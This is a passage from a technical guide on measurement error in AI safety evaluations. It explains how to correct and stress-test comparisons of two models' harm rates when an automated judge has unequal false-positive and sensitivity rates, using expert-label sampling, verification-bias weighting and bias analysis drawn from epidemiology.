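Lee and colleagues suggest relaxing the requirement by sorting outputs by a feature that affects the judge, such as length. The evaluator estimates and corrects for the judge's errors within each group, then combines the results. For example, if a judge's false-positive rate depended only on whether a refusal described the danger, the rates estimated for each kind of refusal from one model could be used for another, even if the models produced the two kinds in different proportions. The method still fails if the models also differ in an unmeasured feature that affects the judge, such as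 how well the harm is hidden.

Sharing is also defensible if the possible bias is small compared with the gap between the models' rates. Suppose a jailbreak benchmark gives corrected rates of 40% and 20%, the judge's J is 0.70, and labels from earlier evaluations suggest that its sensitivity differs by at most 5 points between models and its false-positive rate by at most 1. The bias in the lower rate is at most about (0.20 × 5 + 0.80 × 1) / 0.70, or 2.6 points, which is much smaller than the 20-point gap. If the rates were 0.8% and 0.5%, the same discrepancies could cause a bias much larger than the gap.

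Fiedler advises estimating the judge's error rates separately for each model before sharing them across models, which uses up some of the labels that sharing was meant to save. An evaluator who has established that the rates are stable for a particular judge and set of models can reuse them in later evaluations of those models. In Fiedler's simulations, when J was 0.30 on one model and 0.60 on the other, the shared correction was more biased than the raw verdicts.

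### Why ratios need their own intervals

If the judge has the same error rates on both models, the corrected difference is (p_A − p_B) / J, which depends on F only through J. The corrected ratio is (p_A − F) / (p_B − F), which does not contain J.

The judge that flags 1% of harmless outputs from both models reports harm rates of 4.56% and 2.78%. If experts found 10 false alarms among 1,000 harmless outputs, the 95% interval for F would be about 0.5% to 1.8%. Over that range, the corrected difference stays between 1.99 and 2.02 percentage points, while the corrected ratio runs from 1.8 to 2.8. Labelling more harmless outputs would therefore make the ratio much more precise but barely improve the estimate of the difference.

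With model-specific estimates, the interval for a ratio is lopsided because the safer model's uncertain harm rate is in the denominator. In the precision table, the Rogan–Gladen interval for the gap is 0.4 to 3.6 points. The corresponding interval for the ratio, allowing for uncertainty in both rates, is 1.1 to 7.1. It contains every ratio R for which the estimated A rate minus R times the estimated B rate is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. Dividing the gap's limits by B's rate of 2% and adding 1 gives a much narrower interval, 1.2 to 2.8, because it treats the 2% as exact.

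The bootstrap uses the same procedure whether the result is a difference, a ratio or a percentage change. The evaluator repeatedly resamples the labelled and unlabelled outputs separately, with replacement, redoes the whole correction each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Fiedler ran 10,000 repetitions and drew the same questions for both models each time, so that the interval reflected how similarly the two models performed on each question.

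A ratio may have no usable upper limit if the safer model's corrected rate could be zero. The Rogan–Gladen estimate falls below zero whenever the estimated false-positive rate exceeds the observed harm rate. With 100 random labels from model B, this would happen about one time in five. Software such as Lee and colleagues' sets negative limits to zero, which makes sense for a single harm rate but would mean dividing by zero in a ratio. The evaluator can still report the interval for the difference and the lower limit of the ratio.

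## Testing for unequal error and choosing which outputs experts label

An evaluator can safely reuse one set of error estimates for two models only if the judge errs at nearly the same rates on both, which has to be tested. The test and the correction draw on the same limited supply of expert labels. When harm is rare, which outputs the experts label can matter as much as how many they label.

### Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately

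The test consists of two comparisons, one of sensitivity and one of specificity (or the false-positive rate), each with its own interval. Take the judge that ranked models A and B in the wrong order. It catches 90% of both models' harmful outputs but wrongly flags 1% of A's harmless outputs and 4% of B's. If experts label 1,000 random outputs from each model, typical results would be:

| | Model A | Model B | A minus B, with 95% interval |
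|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 36 of 40 | 18 of 20 | 0 points (−16 to +16) |
| False-positive rate | 10 of 960 | 39 of 980 | −2.9 points (−4.3 to −1.6) |
| Youden's J | 0.89 | 0.86 | +0.03 (−0.13 to +0.19) |

The second row shows that the judge raises more false alarms on B. The first row is based on only 60 harmful outputs, so the share of harmful outputs the judge catches could be 16 points higher for either model.

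Fiedler proposes the difference between the judge's J on the two models, shown in the third row, as a diagnostic. If its interval excludes zero, the evaluator should not use the same error estimates for both models. An interval that includes zero is "necessary, but not sufficient" for doing so.

Testing whether a judge's J (sensitivity minus false-positive rate) differs between two models can miss errors that bias the comparison of their harm rates. The difference in J is zero whenever sensitivity and the false-positive rate are both higher on one model by the same amount. For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 1% on model A, and 88% and 4% on model B, has a J of 0.84 on both. If the true harm rates are 4% for A and 2% for B, the judge would report 4.4% for A and 5.7% for B. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate tend to rise together when a judge in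 effect applies a lower threshold to one model's outputs, and the extra true and false positives both raise that model's reported harm rate.

The other reason is noise. The interval for the difference in J combines the uncertainty of both error rates, so an imprecise estimate of sensitivity can hide a well-measured gap in false positives. In the table, the judge's false-positive rate is four times as high on B, but the interval for the difference in J still includes zero.

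Fiedler tested two judges on multiple-choice answers in four subjects, and the interval for the difference in J included zero in six of the eight cases. In two of those six, one of the separate error rates still clearly differed between the models. On engineering questions, Mistral Large recognised 80% of Qwen's wrong answers but only 64% of Gemma 3's, a difference of 16 points (interval 7 to 25). Its raw verdicts put Gemma 3 ahead by 9.3 points when the true gap was 1.2. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model with intervals, and says that J and its difference can warn of a problem but cannot show that a comparison is sound.

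### What it costs to detect a difference

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates r₁ and r₂ at the 5% level, an evaluator needs about this many labelled outputs from each model:

n = 7.85 × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal approximation. Distinguishing a 1% false-positive rate from a 4% rate takes about 420 harmless outputs per model. Random sampling easily provides these because nearly every output is harmless.

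Telling a sensitivity of 0.90 from one of 0.80 takes about 200 harmful outputs per model. At a harm rate of 2%, experts would have to read about 9,800 random outputs from each model to find that many. Those labels would be enough to compare the harm rates without a judge.

### Near enough for this gap

With too few labels, a test will usually find no difference whether or not one exists. If the experts had labelled only 100 harmless outputs from each model, an ordinary test would detect the difference between error rates of 1% and 4% only about a quarter of the time. An evaluator who took a failure to detect the difference as proof of equal error would then use the same error estimates for both models and rank them in the wrong order.

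An equivalence test treats the error rates as different until the data show that they are close. Before looking at the labels, the evaluator sets a margin, the largest difference in error rates that would not change the conclusion. The rates count as close enough only if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies inside the margin. Using a 90% interval corresponds to a 5% test on each side. With few labels the interval is wide, so the test rightly fails to show equivalence.

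The margin should depend on the gap in harm rates that the evaluator wants to claim. Suppose the judge reports 4.56% for A and 2.78% for B, a gap of 1.78 points, and the evaluator will accept unequal error causing at most half of it, or about 0.9 points. By the three-part equation, that allows a difference of about 0.9 points in false-positive rates or about 30 points in sensitivity. The effects of these two differences on the gap can add up, so the safest check applies the margin to their sum. A claim about the ratio of the harm rates needs a much tighter margin on sensitivity.

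If the judge's false-positive rate is 1% on both models, showing that the rates agree to within 0.9 points takes about 2,100 random harmless outputs per model. Halving that margin quadruples the number needed. By comparison, expert labels alone could detect the difference between harm rates of 4% and 2% with about 1,140 random outputs per model. For a single comparison, testing for equal false-positive rates is therefore hardly worthwhile with random sampling, which uses expert labels inefficiently.

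### Sampling by the judge's verdict

All of the judge's false positives are among the outputs it flags, so experts can estimate its false-positive rate by reading a random sample of those outputs. In a sample of 30 from each model, they should find about 6 false alarms for A and 21 for B. Scaling these counts up to all flagged outputs gives false-positive rates of about 1% for A and 4% for B, a difference nearly five times its standard error. If the judge has labelled so many outputs that its flag rates are almost exact, the equivalence test with a margin of 0.9 points would need about 60 flagged outputs per model instead of 2,100 harmless ones.

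Sensitivity estimates benefit much less, because the missed harms are scattered among thousands of unflagged outputs. At a harm rate of 2% and a false-positive rate of 1%, telling a sensitivity of 0.90 from one of 0.80 still takes about 8,700 labels per model, compared with 9,800 under random sampling.

Sampling by verdict also sets a trap. Take the sample used earlier for the predictive-value method, 200 of B's 572 flagged outputs (about 63 harmful) and 800 of its 9,428 unflagged ones (about 2 harmful). It is tempting to pool the 1,000 labels and read off the error rates, which gives:

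sensitivity = 63 / (63 + 2) = 97%

false-positive rate = 137 / (137 + 798) = 15%

The true figures are 90% and 4%. Flagged outputs make up a far larger share of the pooled sample than of the benchmark, so the sample understates the miss rate and overstates the false alarm rate. Putting the sample's figures into the Rogan–Gladen formula would give model B a harm rate of −11%.

This is the verification bias known from medical studies, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. The evaluator weights each label by the number of outputs it represents. Each flagged label from B stands for 572 / 200, or 2.86, outputs, and each unflagged one for 9,428 / 800, or 11.8. The weighted sensitivity is

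(63 × 2.86) / (63 × 2.86 + 2 × 11.8) = 88%

and the weighted false-positive rate is 4.0%.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical cancer-screening example. Of 500 patients, 100 have abnormal scans, and doctors biopsy 75 of those but only 40 of the 400 with normal scans. Calculated from the biopsied patients alone, sensitivity is 91% and specificity is 58%. Weighting to correct for the unequal biopsy rates changes these to 57% and 91%. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review found verification bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

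Leaving the labels unweighted can also make equal error rates look unequal. Suppose the judge flags 1% of harmless outputs from both models, and experts again label 200 flagged and 800 unflagged outputs from each. The pooled false-positive rates would be about 5% for A and 8% for B, because harm is rarer in B's outputs and so more of B's flags are false. That difference would be statistically significant in an ordinary test (p ≈ 0.01).

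The weighting works only if the experts label a random sample within each verdict group. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, explain that when the test result alone determines who gets the definitive examination, the predictive values, which the correction relies on, stay unbiased. If other information also affects who gets it, the predictive values can be biased. An evaluator who lets experts choose the most interesting flagged outputs breaks this condition.

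Flagged and unflagged outputs also need the same reference standard. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a quick test for elbow fractures. Patients who tested positive were supposed to have an X-ray and those who tested negative a follow-up phone call, though some patients with negative tests had X-rays too. When de Groot and colleagues used only the X-rays, the share of negative results that were correct fell below the 97% needed to rule out a fracture. Evaluators would make the same mistake if they sent flagged outputs to specialists and unflagged ones to cheaper annotators, who might not recognise the harm that the judge had missed.

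### When the experts find almost no missed harm

Weighting removes the bias from a sensitivity estimate, but a few labels can still change the estimate greatly. In the cancer example, 2 of the 40 patients biopsied after normal scans had the disease, which gives a corrected sensitivity of 77%. With 1 such patient it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a published study of a cervical-cancer test that found no false negatives and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One false negative would have reduced that figure to 70%.

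They also simulated screening studies with 5,000 participants, of whom 10% had the disease and 10% received the definitive test. The corrected estimates of accuracy were about right on average, but their 95% intervals contained the true value in only 77% of the simulations.

The sensitivity estimate for model B is fragile in the same way. One missed harm among the 800 unflagged labels would give a sensitivity of 94%, two would give 88% and four 79%. About 18% of such samples would contain no missed harms. The bootstrap would then report a sensitivity of 100% with no uncertainty, because every resample would also contain no misses. The evaluator should instead use an upper limit on the miss rate. Finding no misses in 800 labels is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of up to about 3 / 800. At that limit, B's unflagged outputs would contain about 35 missed harms, and its sensitivity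 would be about 84%.

### Dividing a fixed number of labels

An evaluator who has settled on correcting each model separately still has to decide how many labels to spend on each model and verdict. The predictive-value method adds up the harm in a model's flagged and unflagged outputs. Let W be the share of a model's outputs in one of these groups and h the share of the group that is harmful. If experts label m outputs from the group, its contribution has a variance of

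W² · h(1 − h) / m = W²S² / m, where S = √(h(1 − h))

This again assumes that the judge has labelled so many outputs that W is known almost exactly. If the samples are independent, the variance of the corrected difference is the sum of four such terms, for A's and B's flagged and unflagged outputs. One more label in a group reduces its term by about W²S² / m². If this reduction were larger in one group than in another, moving a label to that group would lower the variance, so the best division makes the reduction equal in all four groups. This means m must be proportional to W × S.

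| Group | W | h | S | W × S | Share of 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, flagged | 4.56% | 78.9% | 0.408 | 0.0186 | 247 |
| A, unflagged | 95.44% | 0.42% | 0.065 | 0.0617 | 821 |
| B, flagged | 5.72% | 31.5% | 0.464 | 0.0266 | 354 |
| B, unflagged | 94.28% | 0.21% | 0.046 | 0.0434 | 578 |

About 53% of the labels go to A's outputs. Flagged outputs make up only about 5% of each model's outputs but get 23% of A's labels and 38% of B's. B's flagged outputs need more labels because most of its flags are wrong.

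The standard error of the corrected gap is then 0.34 points, and the 95% interval is 1.3 to 2.7 points. With 1,000 random labels from each model, the standard error is 0.51 points, and reducing it to 0.34 would take about 4,600 random labels in total. Splitting the 2,000 labels evenly among the four groups gives a standard error of 0.37 points, so the exact division matters much less than sampling by verdict.

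An evaluator who wants the ratio divides W × S by each model's harm rate, because the error matters relative to that rate. This gives B, the safer model, about 64% of the labels. The split between flagged and unflagged outputs within each model stays the same.

The evaluator has to guess h in advance, usually from a small pilot. If the pilot finds no harm among the unflagged outputs, S is zero and the formula assigns them no labels, so the judge's misses go unmeasured. Adding one imaginary harmful output and one imaginary harmless output to each group's pilot counts avoids this.

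A second judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed to estimate missed harm. Suppose it flags 200 of A's 9,544 outputs that the first judge didn't flag, including 30 of the 40 harmful ones. If those 200 are treated as a separate group and sampled more heavily, experts need only about 37% as many labels to estimate A's missed harm with the same precision. The second judge's errors don't bias the estimate, because it only affects which outputs experts are likely to label, and the weights account for that.

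### Lee and colleagues' allocation

Lee and colleagues propose a different division for the Rogan–Gladen correction, based on the outputs' true labels instead of the judge's verdicts. Experts first label a small pilot, for example ten outputs of each true label. The evaluator uses it to estimate the judge's two error rates, then divides the remaining labels. Restated for harm, the rule is

harmless labels / harmful labels ≈ (1/p − 1) × √(F / (1 − Se))

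where p is the observed harm rate. For model B this gives a ratio of about 10, or some 90 harmful and 910 harmless outputs in 1,000 labels. In their simulations with 200 labels, the rule gave shorter intervals than an even split.

The rule assumes a nearly perfect judge, whose observed rate p is close to the true rate. For B, the observed rate is almost three times the true rate, and the exact optimum is to label about 32 harmless outputs for each harmful one. Using the rule instead raises B's standard error only from 0.73 to 0.74 points.

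A bigger obstacle is that nobody knows an output's true label until an expert reads it. At a harm rate of 2%, experts must read about 500 outputs to find ten harmful ones for the pilot, and about 4,500 to find 90. Using an archive of known harmful outputs avoids this reading, but *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that studies which sample sick and healthy people separately tend to select clear-cut cases, which brings back the spectrum effect.

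Lee and colleagues' rule is also designed for estimating one model's rate, not the difference between two models' rates. Even if experts could pick outputs by true label with no extra work, 1,000 labels per model at each model's best ratio would leave a standard error of 0.82 points on the difference, compared with 0.34 when sampling by the judge's verdict. The rule makes more sense when harm is common, as on some jailbreak benchmarks, or when the evaluator already has a representative set of labelled outputs.

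### The same prompts, with names and verdicts hidden

Labelling both models' answers to the same prompts usually makes the comparison more precise. If experts label both answers to 1,000 random prompts and the models' failures have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap without a judge is 0.55 points, compared with 0.76 for separate sets of prompts. Fiedler recommends calculating the variance from the difference on each prompt. Shared prompts also ensure that a difference in the judge's error rates reflects the models' answers and not a different mix of subjects.

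Pairing conflicts somewhat with sampling by verdict, because the flagged answers from A and B will often be on different prompts. As a compromise, the evaluator can sort the prompts into four groups, according to whether the judge flagged both answers, only A's, only B's or neither, and sample more heavily from the first three. Experts then label both answers to each chosen prompt, and the evaluator weights the results by group.

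Experts should not know which model wrote an answer, for the same reasons that apply to comparing versions before and after safety training. Hiding the judge's verdict matters just as much when the sample is full of flagged outputs. Suppose experts can see the flags and defer to the judge on a fifth of its false alarms. Even if they treat both models alike, the estimated harm rate rises from 4% to 4.2% for A and from 2% to 2.8% for B, because B has more false alarms, and the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.4. It is harder for experts to guess the verdict or which answers are paired if flagged and unflagged outputs are shuffled into one batch and the two answers to each prompt are separated.

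### When experts disagree

Experts make mistakes too, and Walter and Irwig point out that treating one observer as free of error biases the estimated error rates of the others. The effect can be large in the unflagged group. If an expert wrongly labels 0.5% of harmless outputs as harmful, the 800 unflagged outputs from B would produce about four false findings alongside two real ones. B's estimated harm rate would rise from 2% to about 2.5% and A's from 4% to about 4.5%. The difference between the rates would hardly change, but their ratio would fall from 2.0 to 1.8. Having two more experts read every output that the first one labelled harmful, flagged or not, would remove most of these errors and add only about 70 outputs to the extra readers' work. It would not catch harmful outputs that the first expert missed.

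Cohen's kappa is a poor measure of experts' accuracy when harm is rare. Walter and Irwig note that kappa falls as a condition becomes very rare or very common, even if the observers' error rates stay the same. Two experts who each correctly flag 95% of harmful outputs and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, with independent errors, would have a kappa of 0.88 on a set that is half harmful and 0.62 on one that is 2% harmful.

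With three or more observers whose errors are independent, we can estimate everyone's error rates without treating anyone as correct. Three observers who each say yes or no produce eight patterns of answers. The frequencies of those patterns give seven independent numbers, which matches the seven unknowns (the true rate and two error rates for each observer). Walter and Irwig applied the method to three radiologists who read chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers, and estimated miss rates of 24%, 36% and 25%. Taking the majority opinion as the truth gave only 15%, 25% and 16%, because whenever two readers missed a case, the majority counted it as healthy. Even with that many X-rays, the standard errors of the estimated miss rates were 11 to 17 percentage points.

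An evaluator could estimate the judge's error rates on A and on B by using two experts and the judge as the three observers and fitting the statistical model separately for each. The weakness of this method is that it assumes the observers make errors independently. A well-disguised harm may fool both experts and the judge, and the method would then treat their agreement as evidence that the output is harmless. If one model's harms are better disguised than the other's, the estimates will make that model look safer than it is.

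## How much judge error would overturn a conclusion

Evaluators need expert labels on both models' outputs to correct a comparison, and many have few or none. They can still work out which error rates would change the conclusion and consider whether a real judge is likely to have them. The answer always depends partly on assumptions, because evaluators cannot determine the judge's error rates from its verdicts alone. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* makes the same point about health data.

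### Finding the tipping point

Take the judge that inflated the gap between models A and B by reporting 7.44% for A and 2.78% for B. Suppose the evaluator has no labels, but assumes that the judge catches 90% of both models' harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of B's harmless ones. B's true harm rate is then 2%. If A's true rate were also 2%, false alarms would have to account for the rest of A's flags:

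0.0744 = 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × F_A

F_A = 0.0564 / 0.98 = 5.8%

A is the more harmful model as long as the judge's false-positive rate on A is below the tipping point of 5.8%. The judge's actual rate in this example is 4%, so the conclusion that A is more harmful is correct.

Stronger claims fail sooner. The next table keeps the same assumptions about B and the judge's sensitivity.

| Claim | Fails if the false-positive rate on A exceeds |
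|---|---|
| A is at least 2.68 times as harmful as B, the observed ratio | 2.8% |
| A is at least 1.5 times as harmful as B | 4.9% |
| A is significantly more harmful, with 10,000 outputs per model | 5.1% |
| A is more harmful | 5.8% |

With 1,000 outputs per model, the gap would stop being significant at 3.8%, which is below the judge's real rate.

Unequal sensitivity alone is much less likely to explain this gap. If the false-positive rate were 1% on both models, the judge would have to catch all of A's harmful outputs and only 28% of B's for the true rates to be equal.

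The evaluator then has to decide whether a false-positive rate of 5.8% on A is believable when the rate on B is 1%, a difference of 4.8 points. On the two Llama models tested by Wan and colleagues, the rates differed by 4.7 points for OpenAI's moderation filter but only 1.2 for the HarmBench classifier. A difference large enough to overturn the conclusion is therefore unusual but possible. This possibility would be more worrying if A's refusals described the danger and B's did not.

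### A grid over both models' error rates

The tipping point depends on the assumed false-positive rate on B, which is also a guess. A grid shows the corrected gap (A's harm rate minus B's, in percentage points) for many pairs of guessed false-positive rates, with sensitivity still 0.90 on both models.

| False-positive rate on A | 0% on B | 1% on B | 2% on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +4.1 | +5.2 | +6.3 |
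| 2% | +3.1 | +4.2 | +5.3 |
| 3% | +2.0 | +3.1 | +4.2 |
| 4% | +0.9 | +2.0 | +3.1 |
| 5% | −0.2 | +0.9 | +2.0 |
| 6% | −1.4 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| 7% | −2.6 | −1.5 | −0.4 |

The gap depends almost entirely on the difference between the two false-positive rates, so moving one step down and one step right in the grid barely changes it. The gap changes sign when the rate on A is 4.7 to 4.8 points above the rate on B, whatever the rate on B is. The grid stops at 7% for A and 2% for B because rates above 7.44% on A or 2.78% on B would imply a negative number of harmful outputs.

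Epidemiologists use similar plots. In *Sensitivity Analysis of Misclassification*, Chu, Wang and colleagues use a contour plot to show how a corrected odds ratio changes with the assumed sensitivity and specificity.

The judge's sensitivity needs a separate check, because if the judge caught only half of B's harmful outputs, B's true rate would be 3.6% and the tipping point on A would fall from 5.8% to 4.3%.

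Six of the 21 cells are negative, but that does not mean there is a 29% chance that A is no more harmful than B. The share of negative cells depends on which rows the evaluator chose to print, and reading it as a probability assumes that every cell is equally likely.

A tipping point can also be a number of wrong labels. Crayton calculated how many of the 600 reference labels in each of three comparisons of follow-up prompts would have to be wrong to erase the difference, and got 7, 21 and 50. If the rate of invented claims under each prompt could be off by five percentage points in either direction, only the third comparison would be sure to keep its sign. A five-point allowance is not excessive, since the two language models that supplied labels disagreed on 4.75% of responses, although Crayton did not derive it from that figure.

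### A bound that needs only the observed ratio

Four error rates are hard to specify without labels. The bound from VanderWeele and Li, described earlier for evaluators who know roughly how much the judge's error rates differ, also works in reverse. If two models are equally harmful but A's expected flag rate is R times B's, then the judge's sensitivity or its false-positive rate must be at least R times as high on A as on B.

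In the example, the observed ratio R is 2.68. If the judge catches at least 40% of B's harm, its sensitivity on A is at most 2.5 times its sensitivity on B, so its false-positive rate on A would have to be at least 2.68 times the rate on B to overturn the conclusion. Sampling error lowers this requirement. With 10,000 outputs per model, the 95% interval for R starts at about 2.3, so false-positive rates that differ by a factor of 2.3 might be enough.

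The ratio of 2.68 is a minimum, and in most cases the false-positive rates would have to differ much more to overturn the conclusion. If the rate on B is 1%, the rate on A would have to be 5.8 times as high. A ratio of 2.68 would be enough only if both models were completely harmless, so that every flag was a false alarm. An evaluator needs to go on to the grid only if they cannot rule out a 2.68-fold difference.

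VanderWeele and Li compare their result with the E-value, which measures how strongly a hidden third factor would have to be related to both exposure and disease to explain away an association. A risk ratio of 1.1 has an E-value of 1.43, but measurement error that differs between the groups by a factor of only 1.1 could also explain it. Similarly, a small difference in judge error between two models could explain a small ratio between their harm rates.

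A comparison on real traffic has other biases too, such as differences between the models' users. *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (2020) combines bounds for several biases. If differences between users could inflate the ratio by a factor of at most 1.3 and unequal judge error by a factor of at most 1.5, the true ratio would be at least 2.68 / (1.3 × 1.5), or about 1.4.

### Probabilistic bias analysis

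A grid gives the same weight to likely and unlikely error rates. Probabilistic bias analysis, which Matthew Fox, Timothy Lash and Sander Greenland described for misclassified data in 2005, weights them by plausibility. Fox, Maclehose and Lash, in *SAS and R code for probabilistic quantitative bias analysis*, later published code that analysts can adapt to their own data. Applied to two models, the procedure is:

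1. Choose a probability distribution for the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate on each model.
2. Decide how strongly the error rates on the two models are correlated.
3. Draw one value of each error rate.
4. Use the drawn values to correct both observed harm rates, with the Rogan–Gladen formula.
5. Discard the draw if either corrected rate is negative or above 100%, and count the discards.
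6. Add a random error to the corrected difference or ratio, of the size expected from the number of outputs.
7. Repeat thousands of times, then report the median and the range that contains the middle 95% of results.

The distributions can come from earlier validation studies. *First-line opioid agonist treatment as prevention*, for example, corrected for errors in patients' reports of their treatment 10,000 times, each time drawing error rates from distributions based on a validation study in Toronto. The average sensitivity was 84% and the average specificity 87%. *Sensitivity Analysis and Bias Analysis* (Greenland, 2014) warns against treating another study's 95% confidence interval as if it had a 95% chance of containing the error rate in a new setting. The interval doesn't account for differences between the settings, so the distribution should be wider. The same is true when a judge's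 error rates were measured on a different benchmark or an older model.

Discarded draws are informative because they are combinations of error rates that the observed data contradict. A guide to the R package episensr on R-universe recommends shifting the distributions if more than 10% of draws are discarded. Greenland notes that if impossible draws are common, the resulting interval no longer matches the one from a proper Bayesian analysis, whether or not the analyst discards them.

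An evaluator who has some labels can use them to estimate the distributions. Crayton did this with 48 labelled responses per prompt. The automatic scorer had found a difference of 11.3 percentage points between two prompts. After 200,000 draws, the corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, and 68.5% of draws were above zero. Labelling every response in the comparison gave a difference of 7.0 points. The correction moved the estimate in the right direction, but 48 labels per prompt were far too few to determine even the sign of the difference.

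### The assumed correlation

Greenland calls it "grossly unrealistic" to draw sensitivity and specificity independently. Within one group, a stricter threshold lowers sensitivity and raises specificity, while a better test may have higher values of both. Between groups, sensitivities are usually very highly correlated, and so are specificities, because the same method measures everyone. A judge that raises many false alarms on one model probably raises many on the other.

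The example fixes sensitivity at 0.90 for simplicity. The false-positive rate on B has a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a median of 1% and a 95% range of 0.33% to 3%. In the first three rows, the rate on A has the same distribution. In the last two, its median and both ends of its range are three times as high, as an evaluator might assume after noticing that A's refusals are full of alarming detail. The correlation is between the logarithms of the two false-positive rates, and the sampling error is calculated for 10,000 outputs per model. The gaps are in percentage points, accurate to about a tenth of a point.

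| False-positive rate on A | Correlation | Draws discarded | Median corrected gap | 95% range | Draws with A no more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as B | 1 | 3% | 5.2 | 4.6 to 5.9 | 0% |
| Same distribution as B | 0.8 | 3% | 5.2 | 4.0 to 6.4 | 0% |
| Same distribution as B | 0 | 3% | 5.2 | 2.9 to 7.0 | 0.1% |
| Three times as high | 0.8 | 7% | 3.2 | −0.2 to 4.9 | 3% |
| Three times as high | 0 | 8% | 3.2 | −1.1 to 5.9 | 7% |

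The first row is equivalent to assuming equal error. When two rates have the same distribution and a correlation of 1, every draw gives both models the same false-positive rate. That rate is uncertain, but it cancels from the difference, so nearly all the remaining width comes from sampling error. An evaluator could run 10,000 draws and report a narrow range that appears to allow for judge error but leaves out differences in error between models, which can change their ranking.

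Lowering the correlation widens the range but leaves its centre at 5.2 points. The first three ranges all exclude the true gap of 2 points because those analyses assume that the judge is no more likely to raise false alarms on A than on B. Only the last two analyses allow for a higher false-alarm rate on A. In those two, the rates would differ even with a correlation of 1, because the rate on A would always be three times the rate on B.

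Some evaluations of AI systems already simulate judge error, but only random error. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) flipped labels at random in 1,000 simulations, at rates based on observed disagreement. Model rankings stayed stable, with average rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.98, though the paper notes that this does not rule out systematic bias. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), a study of how much AI contributes to collaborative work, injected random errors into up to 30% of its judge's labels, and its four main findings still held.

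Randomly flipping the judge's labels at the same rate for both models is a weak test of a comparison between them, because equal error rates preserve the models' expected order. Simulating a different error rate for each model would test the more important risk that unequal errors reverse that order.

### When the adjustment does more harm than the error

The strongest evidence about wrong assumptions comes from epidemiology. In *Potential sensitivity of bias analysis results to incorrect assumptions*, Johnson, Flanders and colleagues (2014) simulated 10,000 people, 10% of whom had a disease. In one version, exposure was equally common among the sick and the healthy, so the true odds ratio was 1.00. In the other, the true odds ratio was 1.29. They then misclassified the exposure, either with equal error in both groups or with sensitivity and specificity five points higher or five points lower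 among the sick.

They corrected each dataset by probabilistic bias analysis, first assuming the right type of error and then assuming wrong ones, with 10,000 draws each time. The next table gives results for the version with no true association, where a perfect analysis would return 1.00.

| Actual error | Uncorrected odds ratio | Corrected, assuming equal error | Corrected, assuming the right kind of unequal error |
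|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate among the sick | 0.75 | 0.56 | 1.01 |
| Less accurate among the sick | 1.42 | 1.95 | 1.01 |

Assuming equal error made both results worse. Assuming unequal error in the wrong direction made them worse still, with odds ratios of 0.18 and 2.46. Allowing for uncertainty about the error rates did not fix this, since the 95% ranges often excluded the true value.

The correlation between the error rates drawn for the two groups mattered here too. When the error was equal and the true odds ratio was 1.00, using identical error rates for both groups gave a range of 1.00 to 1.00, while drawing the rates independently from the same distribution gave 0.46 to 2.19.

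Johnson and colleagues repeated the exercise on real data from 8,123 American women whose weight and height had been both self-reported and measured. The odds ratio between obesity and diabetes was 6.06 with measured obesity and 5.53 with self-reported obesity, so the uncorrected figure was 9% too low. To correct it, they took sensitivity and specificity from five published studies, none of which reported them separately for women with diabetes. Corrections based on wrong assumptions gave odds ratios 26% to 55% too high. The assumption closest to the truth, that women with diabetes reported more accurately, gave an odds ratio 5% too high.

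The study concerned errors in exposure and compared odds ratios, so the size of the effect would differ for harm rates. But the broader conclusion about obesity held under every assumption tested, as no range included an odds ratio of 1. Johnson and colleagues recommend reporting results under several assumptions about the error, and they see bias analysis as a way to produce a range of plausible answers instead of a single corrected one.

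### Can the analyst choose the answer?

Whoever chooses the distributions can influence the result. In the example, tripling the assumed false-positive rate on A reduced the median gap from 5.2 points to 3.2. Assuming a median false-positive rate near 6% on A would make the models look equally harmful, so A's developer has a reason to prefer that assumption.

Greenland accepts that distributions contain arbitrary elements but argues that the alternatives do too. A grid has an arbitrary range, and a conventional confidence interval implausibly assumes with certainty that there is no bias. In his example, a study of antibiotics in pregnancy and sudden infant death, the conventional interval for the odds ratio was 1.1 to 1.8. When he allowed for errors in mothers' recall, it became 0.37 to 3.4.

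He proposes letting readers substitute their own distributions. For a judged comparison, a reader needs only the number of outputs and flags for each model to repeat the analysis, so the developer can publish these without releasing any harmful text. The evaluator can also choose the distributions before seeing the results, or show several side by side, as *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* does with one analysis under equal error and two under unequal error.

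This shows readers the chosen distribution, but that distribution may still be wrong. Readers who disagree about the judge's false-positive rate on A will still disagree about the models. Greenland states that moving beyond such assumptions requires data that determine the unknown error rate.

Expert labels on a sample of A's flagged outputs can test whether the judge's false-positive rate on A is as high as the tipping point of 5.8%. With 10,000 outputs per model, the judge flags 744 of A's. About 24% of those flags would be correct if the false-positive rate were 5.8%, compared with about 48% at the real rate of 4%. At the real rate, experts who read 50 randomly chosen flags would expect to confirm 24, which would give a 95% interval for the false-positive rate of about 3.0% to 5.0% and rule out 5.8%. If they read 100 and confirmed 48, the upper limit would be 4.7%, just below the 4.8%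 that would overturn the conclusion if the judge had no false positives on B. These calculations still assume a sensitivity of 0.90 on both models, and checking that requires labels on outputs the judge did not flag.
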